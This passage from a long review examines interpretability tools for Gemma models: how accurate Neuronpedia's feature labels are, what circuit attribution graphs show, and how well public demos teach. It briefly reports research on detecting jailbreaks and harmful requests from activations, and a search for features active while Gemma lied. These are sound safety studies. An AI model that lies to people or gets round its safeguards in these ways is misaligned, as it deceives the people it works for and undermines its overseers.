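The random sets contained as many features as the story set, but they weren't matched by layer or by how much the features contribute to the model's activations. Switching off features that are often active in ordinary prose will do more damage than switching off features that are almost never active. This difference could explain part of the gap, but it doesn't easily explain the benchmark results. On a test of choosing the right ending for an English-language story, removing the story features lowered Gemma's score by 9.1 percentage points more than removing random ones. On elementary science questions, it lowered the score by 2.6 points less. The researchers also tested whether the same features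 contribute to made-up answers, but three benchmarks gave mixed results.

They had less success separating the three aspects. Switching off the 1,016 agency features lowered the event rating of stories by 1.96, while switching off the 549 event features lowered it by only 1.55. This may be partly because the agency group is nearly twice as large.

Liu and colleagues chose the features before fetching their labels from Neuronpedia. Browsing would have been a poor way to find these features, since only 10% of the labels they fetched across the three models in the study contain the word "narrative".

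### When the argument depends on labels

Researchers sometimes use Neuronpedia only to display results. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how language models represent abstract concepts, links to Neuronpedia pages for five Gemma 3 4B features that its researchers had found by other means. It acknowledges that most of the features they found have no obvious meaning.

In other work, the conclusion depends on the labels. For *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of the Gemma 3 1B chat model on four tasks and identified the features that the training affected most. A program fetched their labels from Neuronpedia, and GPT-5.4-mini sorted them into seven categories, including "collateral" for features with no apparent connection to the training. Collateral features turned up across the tasks, so Chopra concludes that this kind of training may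 be less precise than it looks.

The claim that some of the changed features are unrelated to the task depends on their labels, though the measurements of change do not. If a label describes only the topic of a few top examples, a relevant feature will look like collateral damage. Meng and colleagues found few accurate labels in their sample from a larger Gemma 3 model, so this is a real risk. One way to test Chopra's conclusion would be to switch off the "collateral" features and see whether performance on the task suffers.

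Large searches also produce matches by luck. In the layer 16 dictionary of Gemma 2 2B, an average feature fires on 0.48% of tokens. If its firings were independent, it would fire somewhere in about 38% of 100-token passages. Suppose a visitor has five passages on one subject and five on others. The chance that a feature unrelated to the subject fires in all of the first five and none of the others is

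$$0.38^5 \times 0.62^5 \approx 0.0007$$

That comes to about 12 features in a 16k dictionary and about 300 across all 26 layers. One of those 300 labels will probably seem to fit the subject. With ten passages of each kind, the expected number across all layers drops to about 0.2. Real features don't fire independently, so these figures are rough, but they show why a feature found on a few texts needs testing on new ones.

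A label search has the same weakness, because it always ranks some feature first, even if the match is poor. DeLeeuw and colleagues searched for deception features by label, and most of the features they found stayed inactive while Gemma lied.

### Circuit graphs

Visitors to Neuronpedia can also map how features affect one another on a single prompt using attribution graphs, a method Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. In May 2025, Anthropic released open tools for making these graphs, with Neuronpedia as the public interface. By that August, users had generated over 7,000 graphs on the site.

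The graphs for Gemma 2 2B use Gemma Scope's transcoders, whose features connect what an MLP sublayer reads with what it writes. The nodes of a graph are the tokens of the prompt, the transcoder features that fired, the likely next tokens, and "error nodes" for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to Gemma 3 4B, gives the ingredients of the link from one feature $s$ to a later feature $t$. Put together, they come to

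$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \,\big(\mathbf{w}_t \cdot J\,\mathbf{d}_s\big)$$

Here $a_s$ is how strongly $s$ fires, $\mathbf{d}_s$ is its decoder direction and $\mathbf{w}_t$ holds the encoder weights of $t$. The matrix $J$ describes how the model carries a change from $s$ to $t$ with its attention patterns held fixed. If $s$ fires at 5 and the bracket equals 0.4, then $s$ contributes 2 to the score of $t$. The software removes weak nodes and links, and the user sorts the remaining features into named groups.

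The example on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* page is "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma completes with "Austin". A reader of the graph might propose that Gemma goes from Dallas to Texas, combines Texas with the idea of a capital, and arrives at Austin. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, tested this by changing groups of features in the graph:

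| Change | Gemma's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "capital" group | Texas |
| Suppress the "Texas" group | Albany |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

Albany is the most informative of these answers. It is the capital of New York, so Gemma had apparently lost the information about which state was meant, but not that the answer should be a state capital. Lin calls the results "pretty strong evidence" for the explanation but not proof. The post doesn't report a control, such as suppressing an unrelated group by the same amount.

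The chain is also incomplete. In a joint review on Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations found "shortcut" paths for a similar Dallas prompt that lead straight from Dallas to Austin, alongside the route through Texas. They describe a graph as a hypothesis to test about how the model handled one prompt, rather than about its general method. Sometimes the error nodes account for so much that nobody can trace the important steps. Since the graph holds attention fixed, it can't show why information moved from one word to another. A 2026 extension on Neuronpedia adds attention nodes for Qwen3 1.7B, but not for Gemma.

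In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) wrote 100 two-step questions like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. GPT-5 mini described each feature in the graph from five of Neuronpedia's example texts and its promoted and suppressed tokens, then sorted the descriptions into groups. In 97 of the 100 graphs, it produced a group for the middle step. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the group's activations made the correct answer more likely, even on questions that Gemma had originally got wrong. Gemma therefore seems to commonly answer such questions by way of the state or country, as in the Dallas graph.

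### How labels change the reading of a graph

A graph can contain hundreds of features, and few people will open every feature's page, so readers mostly rely on the labels. A small difference in wording can add or remove a step in the reasoning they think the model followed. Neuronpedia has two labels for feature 56219 at layer 9 of the Gemma 2 9B chat model, "mentions of the city of Dallas" and "Dallas, Texas". This feature isn't in the Dallas graph, which uses a different model. But if a node like it had the first label, a reader would look for Texas further on in the graph. If it had the second, they might think Gemma had already identified the state.

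Lin (2025) gives an example from the transcoders in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the site's older prompt, labelled feature 14110 at layer 20 "citation numbers". But in every example, the token after the one that activates the feature most strongly is "8", and a newer prompt that lists those next tokens produced the label "say 8". A reader relying on the first label might conclude that the feature represents references, when the newer label indicates that it helps Gemma predict the next character.

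Neuronpedia ran the newer prompt only on layers 16 to 25 and made those labels the default in graphs, so at that point a graph of Gemma 2 2B had labels from the newer prompt in its later layers and from other prompts in its earlier ones. Part of the apparent progression from recognising words to choosing an answer could come from that change of prompt. Some of it is probably real, because Arad and colleagues found the same shift using scores that don't involve labels.

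Patel and colleagues compared their automatic groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to that group. It succeeded 81–83% of the time for automatic groups of similar size to the human ones, and 67% of the time for the human groups. That test favours the automatic method, which groups features because their descriptions sound alike. When the language model had to pick out example texts instead, it succeeded about 82% of the time for both kinds of group. People may also group features by their place in the graph, which the automatic method ignores. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) relies less on descriptions and groups features by how they respond to new prompts related to the original one.

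Patel and colleagues found that the group labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture structure that other research had established. The transcoders may be partly responsible. According to the joint review, there is evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but graphs of the same task show a lookup table, with separate features for particular combinations of numbers. Better labels wouldn't recover the helix from such a graph.

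Automatic labelling also makes it possible to browse graphs in bulk. Patel and colleagues made 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and read the top ten. Two seemed worth reporting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the sentence doesn't mention water. Gemma's next words were "of the Flathead River", so the researchers suggest that it was planning ahead, but it may just associate "North Fork" with rivers. The paper doesn't report changing the river features to test this, and a striking pattern is less surprising when it has been picked from 1,000 graphs.

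### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders could beat simpler methods at a practical task, detecting harmful requests from activations at layer 20 of the Gemma 2 9B chat model. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and evaluated them on a harder set of 3,850 from other datasets. The harder set included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get round a model's safeguards, and harmless requests that look harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

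A linear probe on the raw activations scored 0.999 on the harder test, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The best single Gemma Scope feature couldn't fit the training examples. Combining about 20 features worked on familiar data but did noticeably worse on the harder test. The team had expected the opposite, because a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

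One cause was that Gemma Scope's reconstructions leave out some information. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the reconstructions instead of the real activations, its score on the harder test fell by about 0.05. The idea of "harmful intent" may also be too complicated to build from a few features, even in a perfect dictionary. The team couldn't tell how much each cause contributed.

Reading the features did help expose a flaw in the training data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. It separated them well because only the harmless training set contained questions. The team corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a discovery by browsing, since somebody looked at what a feature responds to and noticed a problem. It also shows that a feature can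 sort texts well for a reason unrelated to their meaning. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) could find such flaws about as well with simple methods that don't use autoencoders.

Google DeepMind's team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues write that their own results would not have been enough to prompt this decision, but other groups had reported similar disappointments, including AxBench's steering results. They also describe typing an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia and finding that the active features "do not seem to perfectly correspond to a crisp explanation". They suspected that the field had invested too much in the method, but still recommended it for exploring puzzling behaviour in models.

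The team nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, hoping that other researchers would find it useful, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. In its official post, Google gives as reasons that some behaviour appears only in larger models and that the new tools for chat models could help people study jailbreaks, refusals and whether a model's stated reasoning matches its internal state. Google also credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucination, on finding secrets that a model knows, and on training safer models. The hallucination research probably includes work by Ferrando and colleagues, two of whom are on the Google DeepMind team.

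## Who has the public demo reached, and what does it teach?

Anyone with a web browser can use the Gemma Scope demo, but there appears to be no published study of what people learn from it. Evidence of its reach is indirect, because the available figures mostly measure requests to Neuronpedia and interest from programmers, who may never have opened the demo.

### The 2024 demo as a lesson

In *Exploring Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues first tell visitors that AI models are "grown, not designed", so what happens inside them is a mystery, and that interpretability is the science of finding out. Beginners then choose "Get Started", while people who already know what a sparse autoencoder is can go straight to browsing the dictionaries or to a more advanced steering page. In the hands-on part, visitors steer Gemma 2 2B with different features, vary the strength and see how its writing changes.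 They need "no setup and no GPU", as Neuronpedia says of its tools, because the site's servers run the model.

The demo marks its extra notes with two icons, an exclamation mark for "Caveats and Warnings" and a scientist for "Advanced Technical Details". Visitors open a note by hovering over or clicking its icon. This keeps the main text short, but a visitor could finish the lesson without reading any warnings. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, argue that an interface should show a result and explain its limits in the same place and at the same time, because people won't otherwise read the two together. Even a note in the right place can go unread if opening it is optional. Their argument is a design principle that they didn't test separately.

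Google's descriptions of features also vary in how careful they are. In the launch post, Lieberum and colleagues write that researchers "hope" the autoencoder will find the features the model really uses, and that their example feature is "apparently" related to idioms. Google DeepMind's later web page on their work calls a feature "essentially a detector that lights up whenever the AI recognizes a specific concept". "Whenever" is too strong, since Gemma's "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "short", for instance.

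### Google's illustrated explanation

The article by Hussein and colleagues is one of Google's "explorables", which are web articles with interactive diagrams. It explains more than the demo's opening does before letting readers adjust features themselves. It first shows how a model answering a question about *A Midsummer Night's Dream* might use concepts such as Shakespeare, literature and nature, then uses diagrams to explain the encoder and decoder. Readers then turn up a "cats" feature and watch the reply change, and they can switch to other features with buttons.

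Next, readers click on an unlabelled unit and see how a language model would label it from the texts that activate it. This is probably the most useful exercise in the article, because it shows that a label is a guess based on examples. However, it uses an "illustrative dataset", so readers don't learn how often real examples have nothing obvious in common.

The article then shows 16,384 features as points on a map. A method called UMAP reduces their many dimensions to two, keeping similar features close together where possible. A program groups the points into coloured clusters, and a language model names each cluster. The cluster names, like the feature labels, are therefore also machine-written, and if the language model based the names on those labels, it may have repeated their mistakes.

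Hussein and colleagues call this a "global feature map" of the model and describe the points as "the 16384 features of Gemma Scope". That is the number of features in just one of the smallest dictionaries. The main release has more than 30 million features, so the map shows about one in 1,800 of them. These descriptions could easily lead a reader to think the map covers all of Gemma's concepts.

The article ends with the Neuronpedia demo embedded in the page. The researchers wait until the conclusion to write that there is "still a lot that we don't understand" about sparse autoencoders. By then, readers have used labels to choose features, steer with them and search the map.

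### Safety features in the second demo

Google's demo for Gemma Scope 2 focuses on safety-relevant features in the Gemma 3 27B chat model. It also has sections on circuit tracing and on feature pages with live testing. A box at the top sends newcomers to the 2024 demo first, and Chanin and colleagues gave the same advice in January 2026. Beginners therefore still start with a 2B model from 2024, which is reasonable because the basic ideas haven't changed.

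The harder problem is that someone chose the safety features for display, so a visitor who has seen only those can't tell how accurate labels usually are. In the random sample that Meng and colleagues checked from the same 27B model, only about one feature in nine had an accurate label. Ten clicks on the "Jump to Random" button on Neuronpedia's home page would give a visitor a fairer impression of an ordinary label than any guided tour.

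### Press, tutorials and usage figures

Google DeepMind linked to the demo in its launch post of 31 July 2024. *Making LLMs Explainable*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, invited readers to play with it. MIT Technology Review covered the research on 14 November 2024 in *Google DeepMind has a new way to look inside an AI's "mind"* (2024), and an investment blog reposted the beginning of that article the next day. Google DeepMind (2025) invited readers to try the second demo when it announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. This coverage gave people outside the field a chance to hear about the work, but it doesn't show how many of them tried a demo.

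People who want to go further can watch *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, a two-part YouTube series that Lin announced in August 2025. In it, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire demonstrate how to make and analyse circuit graphs. The series teaches a research method and is much more advanced than the demo.

Lin and others working with Neuronpedia published a few usage figures in 2025. Two outside indexes, ecosyste.ms and SourcePulse's *neuronpedia*, list the number of "stars" (user bookmarks) that the site's code has on the code-sharing site GitHub.

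| Figure | Date | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 API calls in a day, then a record | June 2025 | Neuronpedia |
| Almost 5,000 circuit graphs made by users | June 2025 | Neuronpedia |
| Over 7,000 circuit graphs made by users | August 2025 | Neuronpedia and partners |
| 794 stars and 98 copies ("forks") of the code | April 2026 | ecosyste.ms |
| 1,179 stars | undated | SourcePulse |

The API figure may not reflect a large audience, because a program that fetches every page of a 16k dictionary one at a time makes 16,384 calls, and six such programs could account for nearly the whole record. The number of graphs is closer to a count of deliberate use. Users made almost 5,000 in the first few weeks and a little over 2,000 in the next eight, or about 40 a day, which suggests that people made many of the early ones out of curiosity about a new tool. The two star counts measure interest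 among programmers, and they differ possibly because SourcePulse's is more recent. None of the five figures counts visitors to the beginner's demo.

Outside researchers mostly regard the site as a tool for specialists. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes Neuronpedia as a platform for "researchers and others with a technical background", although Lin's slogan in 2025 was "for absolutely everyone, for free" and the 2023 neuron game was meant to need no technical knowledge. Other feature browsers exist, but *ConceptTracer* (2026) calls Neuronpedia the only application its authors know of for exploring a model's internal representations interactively, which suggests that people in the field think of it first.

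### Do interactive lessons work?

The closest evidence on Google's explorables comes from *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025), which tested four earlier ones, on fairness, diversity, datasets and language models, with 605 people. One of the researchers also worked on the sparse autoencoder article. Some participants used the interactive version, some read the same content as a PDF, and some got no lesson. Before and after, everyone answered questions about risks in realistic uses of AI.

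Scores rose significantly after three of the interactive lessons, and the researchers conclude that the format works. But scores also rose without a lesson. On datasets, the average score rose by 14 percentage points with the interactive lesson and by 12 with no lesson. On diversity, the increases were 12 and 8 points. After the researchers adjusted for earlier scores, the interactive group's lead over the other two groups was small enough that it could be due to chance.

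The lesson on language models did worst, with some decline in all three groups. It let people hide a word in a sentence and see which words a model would put there. The test questions were about the risks of using AI, so someone could have learned how the model fills a gap without doing any better on them.

*Transformer Explainer* (2024) reports a better result on questions about how a model works. Its tool lets people type text into a small GPT-2 and follow the computation in a diagram. Users answered 73.3% of quiz questions correctly, significantly more than people who learned from a blog post or a video. They did comparatively poorly on the MLP, the only topic without interactive elements of its own. These results support the case for hands-on teaching, at least when the questions closely match what the diagrams show.

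Lincroft and colleagues' tool, PatchLens, lets beginners change a model's activations by dragging them from one prompt to another. Moving an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" to the matching prompt about the Colosseum changes the model's answer from Rome to Paris. As with steering, the user edits the model's internal state and watches the output, but PatchLens doesn't use features or labels.

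The researchers randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, then gave them 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text:

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average rating of own understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
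| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |

The people who could edit the model's activations experimented far more, found the session less demanding and rated their understanding slightly higher, but they scored lower on average. The differences in score and self-rating are small enough to be due to chance. One question used the word "weights", which only Transformer Explainer had covered, and dropping that question narrows the gap in scores to 0.91. The study had no test beforehand and no group without a lesson, so it can't show how much people learned from either tool. Still, its results are a reason not to treat enthusiasm or a lot of clicking as a sign of understanding.

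### Displays of a model's internal state

Two studies from the MIT Media Lab tested displays that show ordinary users what is happening inside a chatbot. They used directions for traits such as empathy and toxicity rather than sparse autoencoder features. These directions came from comparing the model's activations on contrasting responses.

In the first, Karny and colleagues had people design an emotional-support chatbot by writing its instructions. Some saw a circular chart of the traits that those instructions activated. People misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse, so they had much to learn from the chart. Those who saw it trusted the chatbot more, but it didn't change how they revised their designs. The researchers checked people's judgements against the model's activations, so some people may have been wrong about the activations but right about how the chatbot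 would behave.

The second study was more encouraging. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, asked 246 people to predict a chatbot's behaviour from its instructions, talk to it, and then judge how it had behaved. People who saw a display did about a third of a standard deviation better than those who saw none, and were less overconfident about their predictions. A chart that changed with each turn of the conversation worked better than a fixed one.

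The researchers checked the accuracy of these charts before showing them to anyone. They wrote instructions asking for each trait at levels from 1 to 10, and the activation scores accounted for at least 90% of the variation in those levels. This result may not apply to most Gemma Scope labels, which haven't been checked this way. The "Drift Calibrator" that Neuronpedia announced in October 2026, made with the MIT Media Lab, seems to come from the same line of work.

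*DimSteer* (2026), a study of a steering interface, had 16 people adjust text with sliders and asked them about effort, control and preference. Their answers don't show whether they understood what the sliders changed inside the model, because a writer can like a slider without knowing that.

### Does it make models look better understood than they are?

The best argument for hands-on access is that beginners can notice things for themselves. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for 13 philosophy students, who used a related technique that shows which words a model ranks as likely at each layer. One student, curious about gender stereotypes, devised a test that took no programming skill, a list that began "man: woman, king: queen" and ended with "pilot:". Several of the model's intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top prediction was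 "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

But the same student was "not sure" how to draw firm conclusions from it about models in general. A beginner who tries steering has the same problem. If a "cats" feature makes Gemma write about cats, the beginner learns that changing a model's activations can change what it writes about, but not whether most labels predict what their features do, or whether Gemma normally uses this feature as its label suggests.

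Research on other explanation tools gives some reason to worry about this. Lincroft and colleagues cite studies in which users wrongly thought a model relied on highlighted parts of an input, and in which even machine-learning practitioners trusted such tools too much. Effects on trust in language models have been mixed, and the second MIT study found less overconfidence. Showing people a model's internals doesn't seem harmful in itself. The greater risk is showing them unchecked labels on well-chosen examples, with few chances to find out that a label is wrong.

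Neuronpedia's team has discussed the problem openly, but mostly in posts for researchers. In its 2024 announcement, *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, the team warned that top-activating examples "can be misleading" and gave this as the reason for the live test box. Lin wrote in June 2025 that automatic labelling often fails. A beginner's lesson could make the same point by having visitors predict a result before seeing it.

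The same exercise would also test the demo. Researchers could show people a label and ten new sentences that fit it, then ask how many of the sentences will strongly activate the feature. Half of the people would take the demo first. He and colleagues found that the answer was usually two or three for default labels on Gemma 2 9B. If people who had taken the demo guessed nine and the others guessed six, the demo would be making people overconfident in the labels.
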